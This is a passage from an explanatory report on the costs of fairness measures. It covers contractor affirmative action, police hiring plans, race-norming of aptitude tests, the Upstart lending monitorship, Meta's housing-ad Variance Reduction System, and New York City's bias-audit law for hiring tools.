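Some of the disagreement probably has other causes. Kurtulus studied whole companies, while Miller studied individual workplaces and excluded employers that always held contracts from the main sample. Miller also has to assume that contractors would have kept pace with the comparison workplaces if they had never won a contract. The two groups followed matching trends before the first contract, which makes this assumption plausible but can't prove it.

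### Did employers get better at choosing people?

Miller suggests that the gains lasted partly because the order led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, which remained useful for as long as they kept hiring.

The argument starts from an assumption that employers judge Black applicants less accurately than white ones, for example because they rely on referrals from a mostly white staff. An employer that knows its impression of someone is unreliable will give it less weight and rely more on the average for the person's group. In Miller's model the weight on the impression is:

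weight = h / (h + H)

Here h is the precision of the employer's impression, and H is higher when applicants differ less from one another. Suppose the average applicant in each group would score 50 for job performance, and H is 1. If h is 4 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, the employer gives its impression a weight of 0.8 for white applicants and 0.5 for Black applicants. When a white applicant and a Black applicant both make an impression worth 70, the employer expects 66 from the white applicant and 60 from the Black applicant. If it hires people it expects to score above 62, it rejects the Black applicant.

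The employer then introduces a job test that adds 3 to its precision for every applicant. The weights become 0.875 and 0.8, and if both applicants also score 70 on the test, the employer expects 67.5 and 66 from them. It would now hire both, even if it raised its cutoff to 65. The test helps Black applicants more because the employer knew less about them before. An employer that has to hire more Black workers also gains more from choosing them well, so the order makes the test a better investment. After paying for the test, the employer has no reason to stop using it when the contract ends.

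Some of the evidence fits this account. Harry Holzer and David Neumark found that employers covered by the order used more screening methods, such as tests and personnel specialists, than similar employers that weren't. Larger employers also screen more, and Miller found that the Black share of staff tends to rise with an employer's size. In a separate survey of four cities, the Black share rose with size only where the person in charge of hiring was white. It fell with size where that person was Black, as the model predicts if managers judge applicants of their own race more accurately. However, the survey covered fewer than 200 such workplaces, and size can affect hiring for many other reasons.

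Miller can't rule out other explanations, some of which involve no improvement in screening accuracy. Black employees may recommend friends for jobs, Black applicants may prefer a workplace with Black colleagues, and managers may lose their prejudices. Any of these would keep the Black share of employees rising without government help. But if better screening is the main reason, the order mostly pushed employers into changes that would have been worth making anyway, and it is weak evidence that firms will keep bearing a real cost.

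President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If former contractors are a guide, employers that had already changed their hiring should mostly have kept their gains. Kalev and Dobbin's results also suggest this, since employers reviewed in the 1970s kept their gains when enforcement weakened in the 1980s. But the replacement order put a new pressure on contractors. They must certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law, and a false certification can expose them to heavy damages. An employer that drops its goals or its outreach may be responding to this new pressure, so a decline after 2025 wouldn't show that the old measures had been too costly to keep.

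### Court-ordered hiring in police forces

Police forces faced far stricter demands than contractors did. After discrimination lawsuits, many had to follow plans ordered by courts or accepted in settlements. Alabama's Department of Public Safety had to hire or promote one Black person for every white person until its upper ranks were at least 25% Black.

Miller and Segal (2008), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, followed 479 of the largest state and local forces from 1973 to 2005. (The first author is Amalia Miller, not the Conrad Miller who studied contractors.) Of these forces, 140 had faced a lawsuit, and 117 of the 140 ended up with a plan. On average, the plans raised the Black share by 4.5 percentage points in the lower ranks and 6.2 in the higher ranks, beyond the national trend. Forces that faced a lawsuit but got no plan also employed more Black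 officers afterwards, but the increase was smaller. Women gained little, and nothing in the higher ranks.

Sixty-seven of the plans ended during the period. Over the next 15 years, the police forces that had been under them lost none of their gains in the Black share of officers relative to forces that had never faced a lawsuit. But they fell behind forces whose plans continued, although the two groups had improved at the same rate until then. The plans had been driving the growth, but the forces didn't need them to keep the level they had reached. Police officers often stay for decades, which would delay any reversal, but 15 years is long enough for a return to the old hiring practices to show.

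Private contractors, by contrast, kept increasing the Black share of their workforce after the pressure ended. A court-ordered ratio sets how many Black officers a force hires but not how it finds or assesses them, so a force could comply without learning much about hiring. This explanation is only a guess. Police forces also differ from companies because they have no competitors, make no profit, and answer to politicians and voters who may want a force that resembles the city.

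It is also hard to judge whether the plans were costly. Miller and Segal didn't measure the quality of policing, and they knew of no evidence on how ending the plans had affected it. They pointed out that a more representative force might do better work, because residents who trust the police are more willing to report crimes.

### Ranking test scores within racial groups

The General Aptitude Test Battery is a set of tests of reasoning, perception and physical coordination. The U.S. Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, provided it to state employment offices, which used it to help decide which job seekers to refer to employers. From the early 1980s, many offices converted each applicant's score to a rank among people of the same race, a practice known as race-norming.

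To illustrate the conversion, suppose five applicants from group A score 240, 270, 300, 330 and 360, and five from group B score 200, 230, 260, 290 and 320. An applicant's rank is the percentage of their own group who score the same or lower.

| Rank within the group | Group A score | Group B score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360 | 320 |
| 80 | 330 | 290 |
| 60 | 300 | 260 |
| 40 | 270 | 230 |
| 20 | 240 | 200 |

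If an employer wants four people and the office refers applicants by raw score, it sends those with 360, 330, 320 and 300, only one of whom is from group B. If it refers them by rank within each group, it sends the top two from each. The group B applicant with 290 then replaces the group A applicant with 300, and the average score of the four falls from 327.5 to 325.

The real conversions used three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* reports that, in one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 gave a Black applicant a rank of 79, a Hispanic applicant 62 and anyone else 38. Employers saw only the ranks, not the applicants' groups, and few understood the conversion.

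Gottfredson, a psychologist who opposed the practice, traces it to a decision by the Employment Service in 1980. Its researchers had concluded that the test could predict performance in almost any job and that wider use would make American workers more productive. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. An employer that relied on raw scores would probably have hired few of either and risked a disparate-impact claim. The Employment Service expected most employers to avoid the test for that reason, so it accepted a slight loss of accuracy to get them to use it.

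No court or regulator had ordered the change. The service was anticipating other people's lawsuits, as New Haven later did with its firefighters' exam. Employers' behaviour at the time suggests the fear was real. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* (1989) reports that proving a test's validity could cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that many employers had "quietly instituted measures to make the numbers come out right" to avoid litigation, though it gives no number.

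The Justice Department took the opposite view of the law and in 1986 threatened to sue the Employment Service for discriminating against white applicants. The service agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it.

### What the ranks cost

The committee's 1989 chapter on scoring, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, measures the cost using the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Under standard assumptions, the gain from hiring the highest scorers is proportional to this correlation.

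The committee worked through two scenarios, each with 30% minority applicants. If the test predicted job performance equally well for both groups, performance had a correlation of 0.22 with raw scores and 0.20 with ranks. If the test slightly overestimated Black workers' performance, as some evidence indicated, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.18. Using ranks therefore reduced the test's benefit to employers by roughly 10% in the first scenario and 20% in the second. If offices referred a fifth of majority applicants, they would refer 3% or 4% of minority applicants by raw score and 18% to 20% by rank.

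If an employer hires the top fifth of its applicants, a correlation of 0.22 means that the average person hired would perform about 0.31 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.20, the advantage would be about 0.28 standard deviations. In the less favourable scenario, the advantage drops from 0.32 to 0.25. The committee considered the loss trivial for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but larger for one with 10 or 20 good candidates per job.

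Whether this counts as a costly fairness measure depends on what it is compared with. The ranks were less accurate predictors than raw scores. But before the new system, offices had typically referred people at random from those above a minimum score, and the committee put the correlation for that method at 0.13 or lower. An employer that switched from the old system to the ranks got better workers as well as more minority workers.

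### The argument over fairness and the 1991 ban

The committee also argued that raw scores treated capable Black workers unfairly, even if the test had no bias in the usual technical sense. It gave the example of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
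| People who passed but worked poorly | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

An employer that relied on the test would have turned away half of the good Black carpenters but only 15% of the good white ones. Yet a Black carpenter who passed was more likely to be a poor worker than a white one who passed, so the test did not underestimate Black carpenters as a group. Both can happen because the test predicts performance imperfectly and average scores differ between the groups. Most wrongful rejections fall on low scorers of any race, and a larger share of Black applicants scored low.

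The committee concluded that an imperfect test shouldn't put a heavier burden on groups that had already suffered discrimination. It considered a second adjustment that would give equally good workers the same chance of referral. This adds the following amount to each minority applicant's score:

adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

In the formula, r is the correlation between scores and performance, and m is the difference between the groups' average scores. If r is 0.3, the adjustment closes 91% of the difference. A perfect test would need no adjustment, because no good worker would fail it. For a test as weak as this one, the formula and the ranks give nearly the same results. The committee recommended that some form of adjustment continue.

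Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific one. She argues that it understated the test's accuracy, which made the case for adjustment look stronger than it was. She also points out that the adjustment benefits the wrong people. The committee justified it as a way to help good workers whom the test wrongly rejects, but every Black and Hispanic applicant receives it, and offices refer the highest scorers first. This objection is stronger than the one about accuracy, because even if the test was more accurate than the committee thought, the adjusted ranks would still have preserved most of its benefit.

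The dispute ended in Congress. The committee's argument had turned up in the legislative history of the previous year's civil rights bill while supporters of a new bill were trying to rebut the charge that it would lead to quotas. They accepted a ban on adjusting test scores, which Congress passed with almost no opposition in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and which is still part of Title VII. Because employers hadn't chosen the measure themselves and weren't allowed to continue it after 1991, the ban is little evidence of whether they would have kept it if they had been free to choose.

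Another way to narrow the gap is to change the questions rather than the scores. The Golden Rule Insurance Company sued Illinois and the Educational Testing Service on behalf of five Black candidates who had failed the state's exam for insurance agents in 1976. Under the settlement, the exam's designers had to prefer questions on which Black and white candidates' results differed least. An advisory committee followed the results for three years and saw the gap narrow only modestly. The exam had to cover detailed subject matter, and in some areas the designers had few questions to choose from. The smallest differences also tended to be on very easy and very hard questions, and the settlement ruled out most of the hard ones.

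## Two monitored companies: Upstart and Meta

The forms that American employers file show who got the jobs, but not what a change in hiring cost. Two recent cases, one in lending and one in advertising, also include estimates of the cost. Upstart, which scores loan applicants for banks, agreed in 2020 to let a law firm test its model. Upstart took most of the firm's advice but refused the part that would have made the model less accurate. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with the Justice Department in 2022 and changed its advertising system to meet numerical targets.

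### The complaint against Upstart

Upstart opened its platform in 2014 with the stated aim of using unusual data and newer modelling methods to approve people with short credit histories. The data included where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study, *Educational Redlining*, which concluded that Upstart charged borrowers from minority-serving colleges more than similar borrowers from other colleges. One example was a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, according to American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart disputed the findings. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later tested the model with much fuller access, took no position on them.

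The pressure grew over the next ten months:

- On 13 February 2020 five Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris, wrote to Upstart and other companies that used education data. They objected to judging people by facts about their college, which regulators had found could break the credit laws in some circumstances.
- On 30 July the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, sent Upstart a demand letter about possible discrimination.
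- On 31 July the senators published a report on their inquiry.
- On 12 August Upstart presented changes to its model to the two groups.
- On 25 August the groups sent Upstart a request for information about its platform.
- On 1 December Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

On the day the senators' report came out, Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) wrote that Upstart's main education measure, by its own account, was the average test scores of a college's incoming students. Less than two weeks later, in the August presentation, Upstart reported that it had switched to another measure. The pressure very likely had something to do with the switch, but Upstart denied any wrongdoing and said that its own tests, which it shared with the CFPB, had found no unlawful discrimination.

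Relman Colfax's reports describe the early changes as voluntary, but that description is weak evidence that they were. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required the parties and the monitor to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that public reports acknowledged that Upstart had entered the agreement voluntarily and didn't imply legal liability.

### The terms of the agreement

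Upstart agreed to give the monitor data, pay up to $1.75 million for its work and adopt its recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups withdrew their request for information and promised not to sue Upstart under the credit or housing laws while the agreement lasted. They also promised not to disparage any no-action letter from the CFPB. In such a letter, the bureau states that it doesn't intend to act against a company over a particular practice. The bureau had issued one to Upstart the day before.

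If Upstart refused a recommendation and didn't relent within 30 days, the groups could end the agreement and sue over its lending. Neither side could enforce the agreement in court. A refusal would therefore leave Upstart facing a possible lawsuit, roughly as it had in the autumn of 2020, but with a public record of what an independent monitor had found.

The agreement also directed the monitor to recommend less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but it did not define how much accuracy a model could lose and still meet that description. This question later became the main dispute.

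### What Upstart changed

Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average test scores of their incoming students and began grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority. More than 400 colleges qualified. Upstart didn't use the federal definitions because they would have covered too many institutions, including much of the University of California.

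Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so Upstart treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Without the adjustment, it would fall below the other group's average.

The adjustment discards the average difference in earnings between the two groups of colleges. If that difference helps predict repayment, Upstart gave up some accuracy. The monitor tested the model only after these changes, so there is no estimate of how much they reduced accuracy or how many more people got loans because of them.

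The later changes mostly concerned testing. Upstart now tests for gaps between groups before every model update and looks for an alternative if any group's adverse impact ratio is below 0.90. The monitor chose 0.90 over the four-fifths rule's 0.80 partly because a lender can predict the effects of changing an automated model much better than an employer can predict those of changing an exam.

A threshold also makes it easier to accept an alternative that helps one group a lot and hurts another slightly. In an example from Relman Colfax, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Upstart would have to reject it if every loss counted, but under the 0.90 threshold the loss for women doesn't matter.

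Upstart also tightened its handling of age. Many credit variables measure time, so they can reveal that an applicant is elderly. Lenders often cap such variables, for example by counting every account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart formalised a similar policy after the monitor found that some of its variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or over. It then accepted advice to set tighter caps on less traditional variables, such as the year of the applicant's last degree.

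Most of these later steps are process measures, or cost little accuracy. The rule for choosing between models could have cost more.

### How much worse a fairer model may be

Black applicants were the only group whose ratio was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters that Upstart or the monitor examined between early 2021 and early 2022. The monitor therefore searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables and retuning the model's settings.

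Upstart judges a model by an error score that covers both default and early repayment, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, Upstart splits its past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one of them and measures the model's errors on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results.

The average would differ slightly on other data. Relman Colfax used five parts to estimate its standard error at 10 points, so a repeat of the exercise would have a 68% chance of producing an average within 10 points of the original and a 95% chance of producing one within 20. The monitor proposed that Upstart adopt a fairer model if the model's average error was within the 10-point range and the model met other conditions, such as not creating a significant new gap for another group.

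Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly. It tests both on the same parts of the data, takes the difference in error on each part and checks whether the differences could be due to chance. These invented figures show how the two methods can disagree:

| Part of the data left out | Baseline's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
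| 3 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 4 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of about 7 points, which gives a range of 493 to 507. The alternative scores 505, so the monitor would accept it. But it did worse than the baseline on every part by nearly the same amount, so the standard error of the difference is less than half a point. Upstart would therefore reject the alternative as less accurate.

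Upstart has the better test of which model is more accurate. Some parts of the data are harder for both models, and comparing the models directly removes that shared variation. The monitor, Relman Colfax, responds that a difference in accuracy may not matter. When Upstart launches a model, it knows that the error could fall anywhere in the range, so it has implicitly accepted results at the worse end. Relman Colfax compares this to some employers' practice of treating exam scores within a narrow band as equal, which federal appeals courts have allowed.

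One weakness of the argument is that accepting an uncertain result is different from accepting one that is worse on average. A commuter whose journey takes between 50 and 70 minutes may still object to a route that adds five minutes every day. The width of the range also depends on how much testing the company does. With the 15 comparisons that Upstart normally uses, the monitor calculated a range closer to 5 points than 10, though it thought this was probably too narrow because the comparisons overlap. A company that tested more would only have to accept a smaller loss, even though the amount of testing has little to do with whether investors would notice the loss.

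The monitor's better evidence came from a test on later loans. The monitor trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it beat the baseline on two of five parts of the data. So an accuracy advantage can mostly disappear when conditions change. However, the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so the alternative benefited from some information about the loans it was tested on.

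### The cost of the two alternatives

Most of the alternatives were too inaccurate or did not raise approval ratios enough. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants | Improved | Improved more, and every group reached 0.90 |
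| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of the banks and investors that fund the loans | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Expected annual return on the loans | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

Model 2 was within even the narrower 5-point range and identified defaulters as well as the baseline did. Model 4 missed slightly more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as risky. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the tests were finished, so the monitor recommended that it apply the method to future versions.

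The profit figures are calculated as if the baseline's predictions were correct, so any model that disagrees with the baseline will appear to lose money. When the monitor checked borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models overestimated how many would default, and Model 4 did so the least. The real loss could therefore be smaller than 3.6% or 12.2%, but it could also be larger, because neither Upstart nor the monitor knows how the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid.

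Upstart would have gained at first, because it earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts and both alternatives produced more accepted loans. The banks and investors would have borne the immediate loss.

### Why Upstart refused

Upstart's reason was that it depends on those banks and investors. It told the monitor that its business relies on making the most accurate predictions possible, and that its funders are very sensitive to accuracy. If loans perform worse than forecast for long enough, funders will move their money elsewhere. Car lenders with flat fees had the same competitive problem when dealers took customers to other lenders.

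Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, gave a further reason in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). He saw no sign that bank regulators were comfortable with weaker predictions of default, and he recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders cared more about volume than repayment. Model 2 is a poor example of this danger, because it predicted default as well as the baseline did.

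The monitor replied that some lenders accept larger drops in accuracy than the monitor was recommending. Upstart answered that this might work for a traditional bank but not for a company that supplies predictions to others. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitoring for Relman Colfax, told American Banker that models often perform quite differently on new populations. He said that if you expect half a percentage point of measured performance to determine whether you make a profit, you are "probably kidding yourself".

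Hayes's team also warned that under Upstart's standard, which required equal performance, lenders would rarely adopt a fairer alternative, however many tests they ran. Developers tune a baseline model to do as well as possible on one measure, so a fairer alternative will often do slightly worse on it. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart, and neither side persuaded the other.

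One of the two substitutes Upstart offered was a special purpose credit programme, which American law allows for disadvantaged groups that would otherwise get no credit or worse terms. Upstart would have offered lower rates to some applicants based on where they lived, and each lending partner would have decided whether to take part. The advocacy groups and the monitor declined to collaborate on it. The programme could have cost money only for lenders that volunteered, whereas a change to the model would have affected all of them.

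The other substitute was adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects gaps between groups in the first model's results and feeds them back so that training can reduce them. Upstart reported that it could lead to substantial improvements, and Hoopes told American Banker that the company had found a way to make its model fairer without losing accuracy. Relman Colfax didn't verify this. If it is true, the technique helps applicants but isn't a costly fairness measure.

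Upstart also limited the technique to cases where a group's ratio is below 0.80, or where there is a significant gap and the model overestimates that group's risk of default. A lender that approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.83, so it would usually get only an older kind of search. Upstart's reason was operating cost, for which the monitor's report gives no figure. The monitor recommended using the technique whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

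The monitorship ended on 27 March 2024. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Hoopes said Upstart's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Ashok Chandran of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said the outcome showed the need for more guidance from regulators.

### Meta's settlements

Meta's case concerns who sees an offer before anyone applies. An advertiser chooses who could see an advertisement, and Meta's algorithms then select which of those people see it. The algorithms favour users who seem likely to respond, so an advertisement aimed equally at men and women, or at Black and white users, can reach mostly one group.

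In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, and agreed to limit how advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could target people. Sapiezynski and other researchers later audited the tools that let advertisers find users similar to their existing customers, including a version Meta had made for these advertisements, and found that demographic bias persisted. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that promises in a settlement don't guarantee fair ad delivery.

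In a separate case, the federal housing department investigated the company, charged it with discrimination and referred the matter to the Justice Department, which filed a complaint on 21 June 2022. The government alleged that the algorithms deciding who sees housing advertisements relied partly on protected characteristics. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to:

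- stop offering the tool for finding similar users to housing advertisers;
- offer them no targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics;
- build a system to reduce racial and other gaps in the delivery of housing advertisements;
- pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed.

The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size and can't explain why Meta accepted the settlement's other terms. Settling also let Meta avoid a trial and agree to terms it had helped to write instead of facing an uncertain court order.

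### How the system reduces the gap

Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, compares the proportions of users by sex and estimated race in two groups for each advertisement. The first group is the users whom the advertiser's settings allow, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each has seen in the past 30 days. The second is the users who have seen the advertisement, weighted by how often they saw it. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, with the method that regulators used for car loans.

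The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets. Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the advertisement's actual audience is 32%, 14%, 45% and 9%. The variance is:

(12 + 1 + 10 + 1) / 2 = 12 percentage points

Meta would have to move 12% of the views from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

To move them, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Each time Meta can show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction, which the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

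total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 to show a housing advertisement, Meta estimates a 1% chance that the user will click, and the quality score adds $0.02. The total is $0.12, so a rival advertisement worth $0.13 wins. If the system estimates that showing the housing advertisement to this user would narrow the gap, it might multiply the bid by 1.2, which raises the total to $0.14 and wins the auction. The part of the system that makes this choice receives a summary of the user and a recent measure of the variance, but not the user's race or sex.

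Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023. Each target is the share of housing advertisements that must stay within the given variance over a four-month period.

| Variance | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
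| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta proposed and paid the consultancy Guidehouse to review its compliance, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Every four months Meta sends Guidehouse figures for each housing advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no advertisements of its own, so it can check Meta's arithmetic better than it can check the figures. Guidehouse also receives no information about costs.

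### The cost to advertisers

Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing so that the system would switch on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They aimed these at balanced lists of Black and white North Carolina voters, and each ran for a day on a budget of $20. They tested 36 pairs, half to measure gaps by race and half to measure gaps by sex.

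The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Gaps by sex were mostly small even without the system. The experiment can't show that the system is quite as precise as these results suggest, because the researchers didn't know the eligible proportions and estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that had the system on. Those advertisements are bound to be close to their own average. The size of the shift is firmer evidence. The hair advertisement's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

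On average, the system also reduced advertisements' reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0%. In four of the six tests of the hair advertisement, both of the groups being compared saw less of it, so the gap between them narrowed partly because the better-served group was shown it less.

The advertisers paid this cost. Meta spends their budgets either way, so it may have lost little revenue. In this report's terms, the system is a costly fairness measure only to the extent that advertisers spend less on Meta because of it. They would struggle to notice the cost, because Meta doesn't tell them how the system changes their bids. Imana and colleagues also tested a method that splits an advertisement's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. A company that can pass on the cost of a measure has less reason to look for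 a cheaper one.

The targets have other weaknesses. They count views, not people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gap by sex. They also count every advertisement equally, whether it gets 1,000 views or a million. Meta is allowed to miss the 10% target for race on 19% of the larger advertisements. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of all views, so a company could meet the target while leaving most views unchanged. Imana and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim that Meta did it.

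### A private agreement and a court settlement

Upstart's agreement never set an acceptable loss of accuracy, and no court had clearly interpreted the law as requiring the company to accept one. Meta's settlement also began without numerical targets, but it could run its full term only if Meta and the government agreed on some. Meta then had to meet those targets whatever the cost or the effect on reach. Upstart risked the end of a private agreement and perhaps a lawsuit, while Meta answered to a judge.

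Market pressure, as well as the legal form, may explain the different results. Banks and investors can compare the returns on Upstart's loans with its forecasts and move their money. Meta's advertisers can't see what the fairness system costs them. A numerical standard might have made Upstart adopt Model 2, or it might have driven away some of its loan funding. Comparing two companies with different businesses, customers and legal problems can't show which explanation matters more.

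Both companies were also monitored because outsiders had already targeted them, and there is no similar unmonitored company for comparison. Upstart was unusually open. It let the monitor publish detailed findings about a commercial model, which Relman Colfax suspects many other companies would have refused to allow. The reports on Upstart end with the monitoring in March 2024, so they don't show whether the company kept its changes afterward.

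A comparison inside Meta avoids some of these problems. Meta chose to extend its system to job and credit advertisements, without binding targets. Imana and colleagues reran the hair advertisement with the job and credit labels on the same kinds of audience. The audience it reached was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the result with no system than to the result under the housing label. The variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but the company and the technology were the same. The obvious difference was that the settlement covered only housing.

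According to the Justice Department, the settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether the system still works for housing advertisements as it did before. Meta could weaken it without telling advertisers, who never saw the adjustments. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could check by repeating the paired test and comparing the results with those from before that date.

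## Rules that require testing: what audits of compliance found

Meta's audit results were best where a court settlement set numerical targets. New York City and Colorado have regulated whole industries instead of single companies, but their rules mostly require firms to test their algorithms for bias and require much less of firms that find it. New York City's law has been in force since July 2023, and academic researchers and state auditors have checked how well it works.

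### What New York's bias audit measures

Local Law 144 covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias, and must publish a summary on their website and notify candidates that they use the tool.

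The auditor calculates the proportion of each group that the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the proportion of each group that scores above the median. The audit then reports each group's adverse impact ratio, using the group with the highest rate as the comparison. Here is an invented example:

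| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

The ratio is 0.90 for all women and 0.82 for all Black applicants, so the tool would pass the four-fifths rule on sex and on race separately. Black women's poor results are visible only in the figures that combine sex and race.

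The employer has to publish the 0.72 but may keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no passing score and doesn't require an employer to fix anything. Federal and state discrimination laws still apply, so the published figure could help someone sue.

The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. Published audits omitted about a fifth of ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous people.

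### A search for the published audits

A few months after the law took effect, researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute tested whether job seekers could find these audits. For their study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

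Of the 391 employers, 124 had no job openings in New York City at the time, so they had no reason to publish anything. Among the other 267, the students found only 14 reports and 12 notices. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, along with large providers of internships, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

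Even so, the researchers couldn't say how many employers had broken the law. An employer without a report might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also be unaware of the law, or have hidden the result of a completed audit. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

The uncertainty is hard to remove because of how the law defines a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same software. One weights its score at 40%, and the interview and work experience at 30% each. The other weights the score at 30% and the interview at 40%. Only the first needs an audit, although the software could be equally biased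 in both cases. Outsiders can't see the weights, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the law.

The researchers also asked employers directly, with help from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent a bias audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply.

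### Why the published results look so good

Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer had removed its report before the students began searching. An archived copy had ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York.

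An employer might hide a bad result because publishing it could cost more than the expected fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose an employer's audit includes the ratio of 0.72, and the employer thinks the city has a 1% chance of catching it if it doesn't publish. Its expected fine is at most $5,475 a year. If publishing would raise its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing is $10,000.

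Employers with good results have much less to fear from publishing them, so the published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general. The published ratios could also improve over time simply because more employers were hiding bad ones.

### What the state's auditors found

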